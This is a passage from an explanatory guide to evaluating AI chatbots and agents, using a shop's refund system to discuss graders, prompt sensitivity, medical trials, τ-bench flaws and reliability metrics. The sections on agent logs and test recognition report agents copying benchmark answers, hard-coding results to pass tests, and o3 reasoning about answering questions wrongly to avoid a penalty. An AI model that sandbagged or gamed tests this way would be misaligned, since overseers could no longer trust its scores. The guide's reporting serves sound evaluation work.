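The shop can use the same table to correct the grader's results. The grader fails 50% of bad replies and 5.6% of good ones. If it later fails 8% of a large batch, the true share of bad replies is about (0.08 − 0.056)/(0.50 − 0.056), or 5.5%. This estimate is rough because the 50% comes from only 20 bad replies, so clerks should ideally score more of them.

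An AI grader that agrees with human raters on one criterion may not agree with them on another. In *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026), an AI grader for a customer-service chatbot reached a kappa of 0.73 with human raters on how naturally the chatbot's questions fitted the conversation. A grader could judge that well and still miss a wrong refund deadline.

An AI grader can also distort a comparison even when it agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another. Agreement on whether the history in a Penda patient's notes contained an error was similar between GPT-4.1 and the physicians (kappa 0.28) and between two physicians (kappa 0.26). Yet AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 22% according to GPT-4.1's ratings and by 13% according to the physicians' ratings. GPT-4.1 may have rated notes shaped by GPT-4o more favourably because both models come from the same company,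 though Korom and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A pilot follows these tests. The shop can begin in "shadow mode", in which the chat model drafts replies that nobody sends while clerks answer the customers. It can then let the model answer a small share of customers, with a clerk reading every conversation. Penda's staff reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess. This was a sensible check before going further, but by the rule of three it ruled out only a rate of unsafe advice above about 3%. In the later rollout, the tool's advice arrived too late to be useful when many clinicians used it at once. Testing had missed this problem, and Penda had to rewrite the software.

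Once the chat model is live, clerks should keep scoring a random sample of conversations every week, including ones that drew no complaint. A customer who wrongly believes the return period has expired may never complain.

### Wording, repeated runs and updates

Rewording a prompt can lower a test score in two ways. The model may give a worse answer, or it may give an equally good one that the scoring rule marks wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, separated the two by running seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. The templates varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions.

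One conventional scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether Gemma-2's answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. Hua and colleagues concluded that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring.

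That conclusion holds better for averages than for individual answers, because an average can stay steady when gains on some questions cancel losses on others. When people checked a sample of the answers, 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% did. These figures cover only 12 wordings, and the shop's customers will use far more.

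Other experiments reworded the questions themselves, with mixed results:

- *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that two small models lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on reworded science questions.
- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices between two actions across 262 reworded prompts. Two other models had first rejected any rewrite that changed the meaning.
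- *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel the structure of a model's output is, found large shifts. Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 on average with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings.

Open-ended tasks may well be more sensitive to wording than a choice between two options, but these experiments differ in too many ways to establish that. *AlienBench* also used only ten responses per wording, so chance accounts for some of the variation in its results. The shop can get a more relevant answer by writing 100 of its own requests in five ways each and counting how many the model gets right all five times.

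Some rewordings add information that should not matter. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises the public on how urgently to seek care. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the patient mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), which would raise a 10% chance of such a shift to about 57%. The shop could look for a similar effect by adding "my sister says you always refund these" to some of its test requests.

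Results also vary when the wording stays the same. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same statistical programming job 20 times. Eight of the programs performed about as well as middling entries from human experts in a 2016 competition. Three didn't run at all, and two produced errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. A tester who ran the job only once could have concluded that the model matched a middling expert or that it couldn't write a working program.

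Finally, the supplier may change the model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same policy questions to five chatbots twice a day for 30 days. The judgments were reasonably stable overall, but the study identified three changes to the services during the month, and users could see little or no sign of them. Some shifted a chatbot's judgments for days or permanently. The shop should stay on one model version if its supplier allows that, and rerun a standard set of requests regularly even if it believes that nothing has changed.

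### Medical advice for the public

A model can do well on all these tests and still bring its users little benefit. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured that benefit directly in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

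The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. In up to two scenarios, each participant chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
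|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. Participants who used the models chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group.

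The table shows roughly where the benefit was lost. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the full scenario but in only 69% when participants described it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

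The bigger drop, from 69% to under 35%, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants had to pick the right ones, but only 39% of the conditions they listed were correct, little better than the models' suggestions.

Tests without real users did not predict these failures. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but how well they did in a given scenario was unrelated to how well real people did at naming conditions in it. The shop should therefore not rely on simulated customers alone.

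The participants were acting out scenarios rather than feeling ill, and the models date from 2024, so today's rates may be quite different. But newer products have not clearly solved the problem. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that, in a test using written cases, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies.

Doctors get the missing information by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. A refund model also needs to ask for the purchase date when a customer leaves it out. The shop can test this by giving volunteers an order and a problem, letting them chat with the model, and then asking what they would do next. The score is the share of volunteers who know the right next step,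 regardless of what the model wrote.

### Decision support in Penda's clinics

At Penda, clinicians used the model, and its advice appeared whether or not they asked for it. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult, which by then ran on GPT-4o. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

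Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. According to the study, they avoided one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. OpenAI funded the study and its employees helped write it, but random assignment and blind ratings make the result more credible.

The improvement depended on getting clinicians to act on the advice. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left serious warnings unresolved. The share of visits that ended with such a warning fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the warnings.

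Fewer errors in the notes do not necessarily mean healthier patients. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not significant. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), then ran a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome, as in the MASAI trial of breast screening. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients.

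Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it, but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. A large benefit is unlikely, and the trial could not rule out a small one or none.

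Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's serious warnings and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The researchers found no harm caused by the tool but noted that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

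AI Consult could therefore be suitable for improving notes and treatment plans, but it has not been shown to help patients recover. It also avoided two of the difficulties in the study of the public, because a trained clinician had already recorded the symptoms and a serious warning was hard to overlook. Users' medical training seems to help in other settings too. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants, students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% without one.

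### General-purpose and specialised models on the same job

The shop might wonder whether a specialised model would do the job better than a general-purpose one. Published comparisons are often unfair. *Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models* (Das, Bhattacharya and Gupta, 2025) reports that the best model specialised in programming beat the best general-purpose one on all six text benchmarks, by 4.5 to 11.7 percentage points. But the winner on five of the six was CodeLlama-34B, which has 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and none of the general-purpose models tested had more than 13 billion. Size alone could explain the result. A fairer test would compare CodeLlama-13B with Llama-2-13B, the general-purpose model of the same size that Meta developed it from.

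Specialised systems have done well where the job is narrow and the right inputs are available, as the random forest in the ADeLe study did against a fine-tuned Llama model. Before AI Consult, Penda used decision trees with fixed rules for some common conditions. Within a year, and with help from other improvements, clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. But the rules could not cover the variety of problems patients brought, so Penda turned to a general-purpose model. Penda's experience shows what each system was useful for but not which was more accurate, because nobody compared them on the same patients.

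The shop can make its own comparison by having the chat model label the same 1,000 requests as the refund classifier. Both systems should get the same information, and the shop should tune both on a separate set of requests. Suppose the classifier gets 960 right and the chat model 970. Requests that both get right or both get wrong don't help to choose between them. If the chat model alone is right on 25 and the classifier alone on 15, the difference divided by its standard error is

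(25 − 15)/√(25 + 15) ≈ 1.6.

A value of about 2 is the usual threshold for ruling out chance, so the shop should not switch based on this evidence alone, especially if the classifier is cheaper. It can use the same calculation to compare a chat model before and after an update.

### What users expect a model to do

In an open chat window, customers choose what to ask based on what they think the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form such beliefs. They collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks in which people saw how a model had done on one question and judged how it would do on another. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' successes and failures often didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a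 weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

This can happen because a good answer encourages people to trust the model with other things. Suppose customers trust a weak chat model with only 50 simple questions, and it gets 49 right. A stronger model explains the refund policy so well that customers also ask it to calculate deadlines and partial refunds, and it gets 95 out of 100 questions right. It makes five mistakes instead of one, and its failure rate is 5% instead of 2%, even if it is more accurate than the weak model on every kind of question.

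Users may also ask a system for things it can't do. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), engineers running a large demonstration network found a chatbot helpful in 68.1% of the cases they rated. They tended to ask it to do things it couldn't, such as check whether an address on the network was reachable.

The shop can measure this mismatch in its pilot by asking some customers, before they see a reply, how confident they are that the model will answer correctly, and comparing their confidence with the clerks' scores. If customers are most confident about deadline calculations and the model often gets those wrong, the shop could have ordinary software do the calculation or send those questions to a clerk.

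## Scoring an agent by what it does

The shop's chat model only writes replies, so clerks can judge it by reading them. Its agent also looks up orders and pays refunds, and a polite message about a refund doesn't help the customer if the agent never paid it. Evaluators therefore score an agent mainly by checking the final state of the systems it acts on, or of copies of them.

### The parts of an agent test

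Suppose a customer called Ana wants her money back for a pair of boots. The shop's records show two orders from her: boots for $80, delivered 12 days ago, and a coat for $120, delivered 50 days ago. The return period is 30 days. To turn this into a test, the shop needs:

- a starting state, which is a copy of the order database that the tester resets before every run (otherwise the second run would find the boots already refunded);
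- a goal, which is the state the database should be in at the end, and which the agent never sees;
- tools, such as one function that looks up an order and another that issues a refund;
- a simulated user, usually a language model that plays Ana from a written brief;
- a scaffold, which passes messages and tool results to the model and carries out the actions it chooses;
- a budget, which limits the agent's steps, time or spending;
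- a check that compares the final database with the goal.

Here the goal is one refund of $80 for the boots, to the card Ana paid with, and no other change. Five runs might end like this:

| What the agent did | Final records | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Refunded the boots | One refund of $80 | Pass |
| Told Ana the refund was on its way but never issued it | No refund | Fail |
| Got no reply from the payment system and tried again | Two refunds of $80 | Fail |
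| Refunded the boots and overwrote Ana's address | One refund of $80, wrong address | Fail |
| Refunded the boots without checking who was asking | One refund of $80 | Pass |

A clerk who read only the messages could easily pass the first four runs. The check has to cover the whole database, not just the boots order, to catch the wrong address. It also has to allow for details that properly vary, such as the time of the refund. AppWorld, a test in which agents operate nine apps, includes checks for such unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). The last run needs a separate check on the agent's steps because the final records look correct.

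### τ-bench and its wrong answer keys

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a customer-service test on this plan, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. GPT-4 plays the customer. In one task, it is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The score for a run is

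r = r_action × r_output,

where both terms are 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the goal, which here means that the agent returned the bottle and changed nothing else. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the required facts, here "54.04" and "41.64". The conversation itself can take any course.

This scoring is fast and needs no human judge, but it works only if the policy and the customer's wishes allow just one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote the tasks to meet this condition and reran each shop task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities. They also acknowledged that an agent can score 1 and still break the policy, for example by issuing a return without the required confirmation.

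The goal states were a bigger problem. In *SABER* (2025), Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon audited the tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues report that the audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one, the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate to a customer whose flight was delayed. The airline's policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer did not want to do. An agent that followed the policy therefore failed. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* lists other errors, including wrong passenger details and requests to change flights that had already left.

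In a separate audit, reported in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found 25 flawed airline tasks, almost the same number as Amazon. They learned of Amazon's work only afterwards. The two audits flagged 29 of the 50 tasks between them, but only 20 appeared in both, so even careful reviewers disagree about what counts as a flaw.

When Kirgis and colleagues dropped the 25 flawed tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. These figures imply that, on average, agents completed fewer than 2% of the flawed tasks in all five attempts. The selection method may explain some of the rise, because the researchers began their search for flawed tasks with those that almost every agent failed, though they then checked each task by hand.

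Removing bad tasks also leaves fewer to measure with. The two most accurate agents on Princeton HAL's list scored 83.1% and 80.8% on the 26 tasks that remained after Amazon's audit. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the difference doesn't show which agent is better.

Newer versions have not removed the problem entirely. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecoms setting in which the simulated customer also has tools and must carry out some steps, as when a support agent talks someone through fixing a phone. Agents did markedly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything themselves. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports no major flaws and only five minor ones in the 114 telecoms tasks. But *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes another τ²-bench task in which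 a customer cancelled two bookings and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708. The answer key had $1,628, which included the cancelled bookings, so the agent failed despite making every change correctly.

The shop's clerks should therefore work through each test case themselves before any agent sees it. If several good agents later fail the same case in the same way, the answer key is the first thing to check.

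### Why scores for the parts do not add up

In a real run, the input to each of the agent's steps is whatever the previous steps produced. Testing the steps separately (finding an order, reading the policy, choosing a tool, working out the amount) would take less effort, but the agent would get correct inputs at every step.

Suppose the agent opens Ana's coat order by mistake. It reads the policy correctly, sees that 50 days have passed and politely refuses the refund. Every step after the first was correct for the coat, so the component scores would show one small error in looking up orders and no other errors, even though Ana has lost $80.

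An agent may also get no sign that anything is wrong. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls it a silent failure when an action appears to succeed but does something slightly different from what the agent intended, and the error spreads to later steps. For example, a tool that accepts a wrong order number and refunds the wrong customer does more damage than one that rejects the number.

Errors that change the database matter most. Cuadron and colleagues compared agents' runs on τ-bench with successful ones. An agent's odds of success on the airline tasks fell by 87% to 96%, depending on the model, for each extra or missing action that changed the database. For GPT-5, this would turn an 80% chance of success into about 34%. The odds fell by only 4% to 19% for each extra or missing look-up. Part of this difference follows from the scoring, since an extra refund almost always makes the final database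 wrong and an extra look-up never does. The researchers also counted actions without judging whether the agent understood what it had looked up, so opening the coat order and misreading it as the boots order would count as a normal look-up.

Component scores can also be too pessimistic, because agents often notice and repair their mistakes. If a job has ten steps that each independently go wrong 10% of the time, an agent that makes no repairs completes about 35% of jobs. If it repairs four out of five errors before they do harm, each step effectively succeeds 98% of the time and the agent completes about 82% of jobs, even though its component scores are the same.

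### What the logs of 21,730 runs showed

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Surprisingly, in 21 of 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer did not make it more accurate.

The researchers also logged every message, tool call and result in each run. They had a language model search 1,634 of these logs from three benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of what it flagged. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded. Runs in which an agent corrected an error were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, although that may partly be because some errors are easier to correct.

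Some scores were too high. In eight cases, agents on a web-research benchmark found the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the research. On scientific programming tasks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. One scaffold supplied for τ-bench included real test tasks among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, which they had to discard.

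Other scores were too low. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. These failures still matter to a shop that plans to use the same software, but they are weak evidence about the model.

The most worrying behaviour didn't affect the scores. An agent that declines to answer and one that posts a customer's card details online both score zero. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal τ-bench scores, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini.

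A language model can narrow down which logs a person needs to read, although it adds another source of error. When Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find flawed τ-bench tasks, it flagged 35, including 23 of the 25 that people had found. People did not agree that the other 12 were flawed. The shop's clerks could likewise go through the refunds that a model flags.

### One score for a model and its scaffold

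The software around a model can change its score even when the model stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in which better scaffolds raised leading models' performance on a software-repair test by up to 20%. In another case, researchers raised scores on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. Evaluators can compare models on one standard setup or adapt the setup to each model. A standard setup treats models alike but may suit some better than others, while an adapted one comes closer to showing what a model can do with good engineering. The right comparison for a buyer depends on the software the buyer will run.

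On one of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's web benchmarks, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse browsing scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so no single ranking of the models would have been right for both scaffolds. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark also beat a general one in 11 of 12 comparisons on software repair and 9 of 12 on reproducing scientific papers, though the general scaffold was usually cheaper to run.

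Statistical analysis can separate a model's effect on a score from the scaffold's only if enough models have run with enough scaffolds. If a model has run with just one scaffold, nobody can tell from its score how much each contributed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard after it had grown to 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and could separate the two effects only partly, because many combinations were missing.

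The budget is also part of the system being tested. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of cyberattack tasks in which agents kept improving as they used more tokens, up to 50 million. A capable agent can therefore look incapable under a low limit, while a generous limit can produce results that a customer couldn't afford to match. The shop should test the exact combination it plans to use, including the limit on steps, and repeat the test if any part changes.

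### Work samples and time horizons

Employers sometimes test job applicants with a work sample, which is a piece of the actual job. Testing an agent the same way avoids much of the need to infer job performance from separate abilities, because the test already combines the skills that the job requires.

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on office work. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own work, which called for results such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Other professionals then compared a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Some leaderboards instead give GDPval results as an Elo rating, a system from chess based on who beats whom. Zhu used ratings of this kind. They show which of two models usually produces better work, but not whether either model's work is good enough to pay for. GDPval also supplies the brief and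 the files at the start, while real clients often leave things out or change their minds.

The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that real clients paid for, and measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. That figure describes the agents of 2025 and is a poor guide to later ones. A particular client also can't tell from an agent's score what to expect, because the score is an average over very different projects. An agent that matched the professionals on half the projects might succeed at nearly all the projects of some kinds and hardly any of the others.

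METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents by how long their tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), it timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and had agents attempt the same ones. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate comes from the same kind of curve as in item response theory, with the length of a task as its difficulty:

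P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

P is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the time horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is 50%), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 0.6, an 80% chance of success requires a task that takes people about 48 minutes, or roughly 2.3 halvings of the horizon. A user who needs 99% success would be limited to much shorter tasks, where a curve fitted mainly to locate the 50% point is unreliable.

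METR's 2025 paper put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, at about 50 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Newer models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Measuring such horizons requires many very long tasks, and paying people to do them for comparison is expensive. If an agent fails few of the tasks in a test, the task length at which it would succeed half the time becomes a guess.

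The main criticism is that these tasks are tidier than real work, with clear goals and results that software can usually check. METR itself found evidence that this matters. In a study that Kirgis and colleagues cite, about half the solutions that passed a well-known test of software repair would not have been accepted by the software's maintainers, often because of poor code quality. Scoring errors can also distort the estimate, as when a bug in HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. An agent with a four-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person four hours, so the figure does not mean that the agent can safely work alone for that long.

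### Ranking agents by how well their results carry over

Most people read a leaderboard to learn which agent will do best on their own work, but a ranking on one set of tasks may not hold on another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking agents by predictive validity rather than average score.

Their main evidence comes from a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked entries on public tasks and then on hidden ones. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two such rankings agree:

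ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. If the public top five finish third, first, second, fifth and fourth on the hidden tasks, the squared differences add up to 8 and ρ is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

For the part of the competition that tested planning, the correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams. For the part that tested carrying out the plans, it was −0.13 across 13 teams. A correlation that low would mean the public ranking was useless for that part, but with only 13 teams the 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

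One proposal uses three tests to check whether a ranking of agents holds under new conditions. The mildest ranks agents on some of a benchmark's tasks and checks the ranking on the rest. A harder one ranks them on some kinds of equipment and checks the ranking on another kind. In one cited study, an agent passed 84.1% of tasks about bearings but only 42.7% of similar tasks about motors. The hardest test rewords the requests, renames the machines or adds irrelevant details. The proposed score is an agent's average result minus a penalty if its rank changes between these tests, and another if its results vary widely from task to task.

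Nobody has yet tested whether this score would pick better agents. Patel and colleagues have not settled how large the penalties should be, and penalising uneven results could also favour an agent that is mediocre at everything over one that is excellent at the single job a buyer needs. They say they would count their position as refuted if, for example, ordinary rankings carried over with correlations of 0.85 or more. All three tests use one benchmark for industrial maintenance, and the researchers concede that they have no data linking rankings to what happens in use, such as how often operators overrule an agent.

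The shop could collect such data on a small scale. It would rank five agents on its test cases, let each handle some real refunds with a clerk approving every payment, and compare the two rankings. With only five agents, the correlation would be very rough, but the shop would learn whether the agent that scored highest on the test also handled real refunds well.

### Effort and recognition of a test

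All these methods assume that an agent tries as hard in the test as it does at work. The shop doesn't need this assumption for the refund classifier, which does the same calculation every time. If the shop copies yesterday's real requests into a test, the classifier will mark them exactly as it did yesterday.

A general-purpose model processes all of its input, including any clues to the task's purpose. For example, an order database with six customers, all called "Test User", doesn't look like a real shop's. The model's training text also includes material about AI tests. The model can therefore behave differently when a task looks like a test, or when it objects to the task's purpose.

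Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that they had been underestimating what models could do on a cybersecurity test, as Kirgis and colleagues report. The scoring had counted it as a failure when a model refused outright or stopped engaging with the task without explanation.

A model that kept working but did the job less well would be harder to notice. Suppose a tester gives a model matched coding tasks, half described as safety research and half as research to make AI more capable. If the model completes 20% of the safety tasks and 30% of the others, anyone who sees only the lower figure will underestimate its coding ability by a third.

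Recognising a test can raise or lower an agent's score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, so it should answer some incorrectly. In other runs, it considered doing this but then answered honestly, so its score showed no sign of this reasoning. Web agents, by contrast, have noted that they had come across a benchmark for AI systems and then copied the answers.

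A tester can spot a refusal by reading the logs, but deliberately poor work may look like an honest failure. The tester can check more directly by giving the agent the same jobs under different descriptions and comparing the results. Showing that a difference between scores of 20% and 30% is not due to chance takes about 150 independent jobs under each description. The shop can also make its test database look like the real one, with ordinary names, old orders and a few messy records, and compare the agent's test results with its first weeks of supervised work.

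## Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time and how badly it fails

If the shop's agent passes 80% of its test cases, the owner still doesn't know whether it would pass the same cases again, or whether it fails by handing a request to a clerk or by paying a customer twice. To find out, the shop has to run each case several times and examine the failures.

### At least one success, or success every time

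Evaluators who run each task k times can report two different figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent completes a task with probability p and the runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

The evaluator then averages each figure over all the tasks. Two refund agents with the same average success can get very different results:

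| | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Agent B always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Agent B is easier to deploy if the shop can tell which requests it will fail on and send those to a clerk. With Agent A, a clerk would have to check every refund. If Agent B's failures share no pattern that the shop can recognise beforehand, its failures on new requests will be as unexpected as Agent A's. Even then, a developer can reproduce each of Agent B's failures and look for its cause.

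Agent A is more useful where someone can easily check the results and a failed attempt does no harm. For example, a programmer can ask it for five versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. The shop can't handle refunds this way because each refund it issues pays out money.

Evaluators have to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. They can estimate pass^2 without bias by calculating the share of pairs of runs in which both succeed. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

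### Twelve metrics for four dimensions

Pass^k combines how often an agent succeeds with how much its results vary. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy, using twelve metrics for the four dimensions they took from safety engineering. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
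| | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether runs cost the same in money, time and tool calls |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool names change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
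| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How close confidence is to the outcome, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations were |

For outcome consistency, a task on which a share p̂ of the runs succeeded scores

(2p̂ − 1)².

The score is 1 if every run of a task ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly between success and failure. Agent B would score 1 and Agent A 0.36. With only five runs per task, luck would raise Agent A's average to about 0.49, because a third of its tasks would happen to succeed all five times. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, credits four readers with spotting the mistake.

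The two action metrics compare pairs of runs. Suppose the agent looks up the purchase, reads the policy and pays the refund in one run, but reads the policy first in another. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the pair scores 1 for action types. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of a possible three, so the pair scores 1/3 for order. An auditor who has to follow the agent's steps may care about the order, but most customers won't.

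Each robustness metric is a ratio:

min(accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, 1).

If an agent's accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when customers reword their requests, it scores 0.75, the ratio of the new accuracy to the original. Because the ratio compares averages, an agent still scores 1 if the rewording makes it fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail.

To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100. Discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC) that testers also use for classifiers. The Brier score is

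1 − (1/T) Σ(cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where T is the number of tasks, cᵢ is the confidence on task i as a fraction, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

An agent that gets 80% of refunds right and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which refunds to check. Its Brier score is 0.84, on a scale where 1 is best. Another agent with the same accuracy might report 95% confidence on every success and 30% on every failure. Its calibration score is lower, at 0.90, but its Brier score is 0.98, and a clerk who checked every refund rated below 50% would find all the mistakes. The shop would need to ask for the agent's confidence before paying the refund, whereas the researchers asked after the task was over.

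### How 15 models performed

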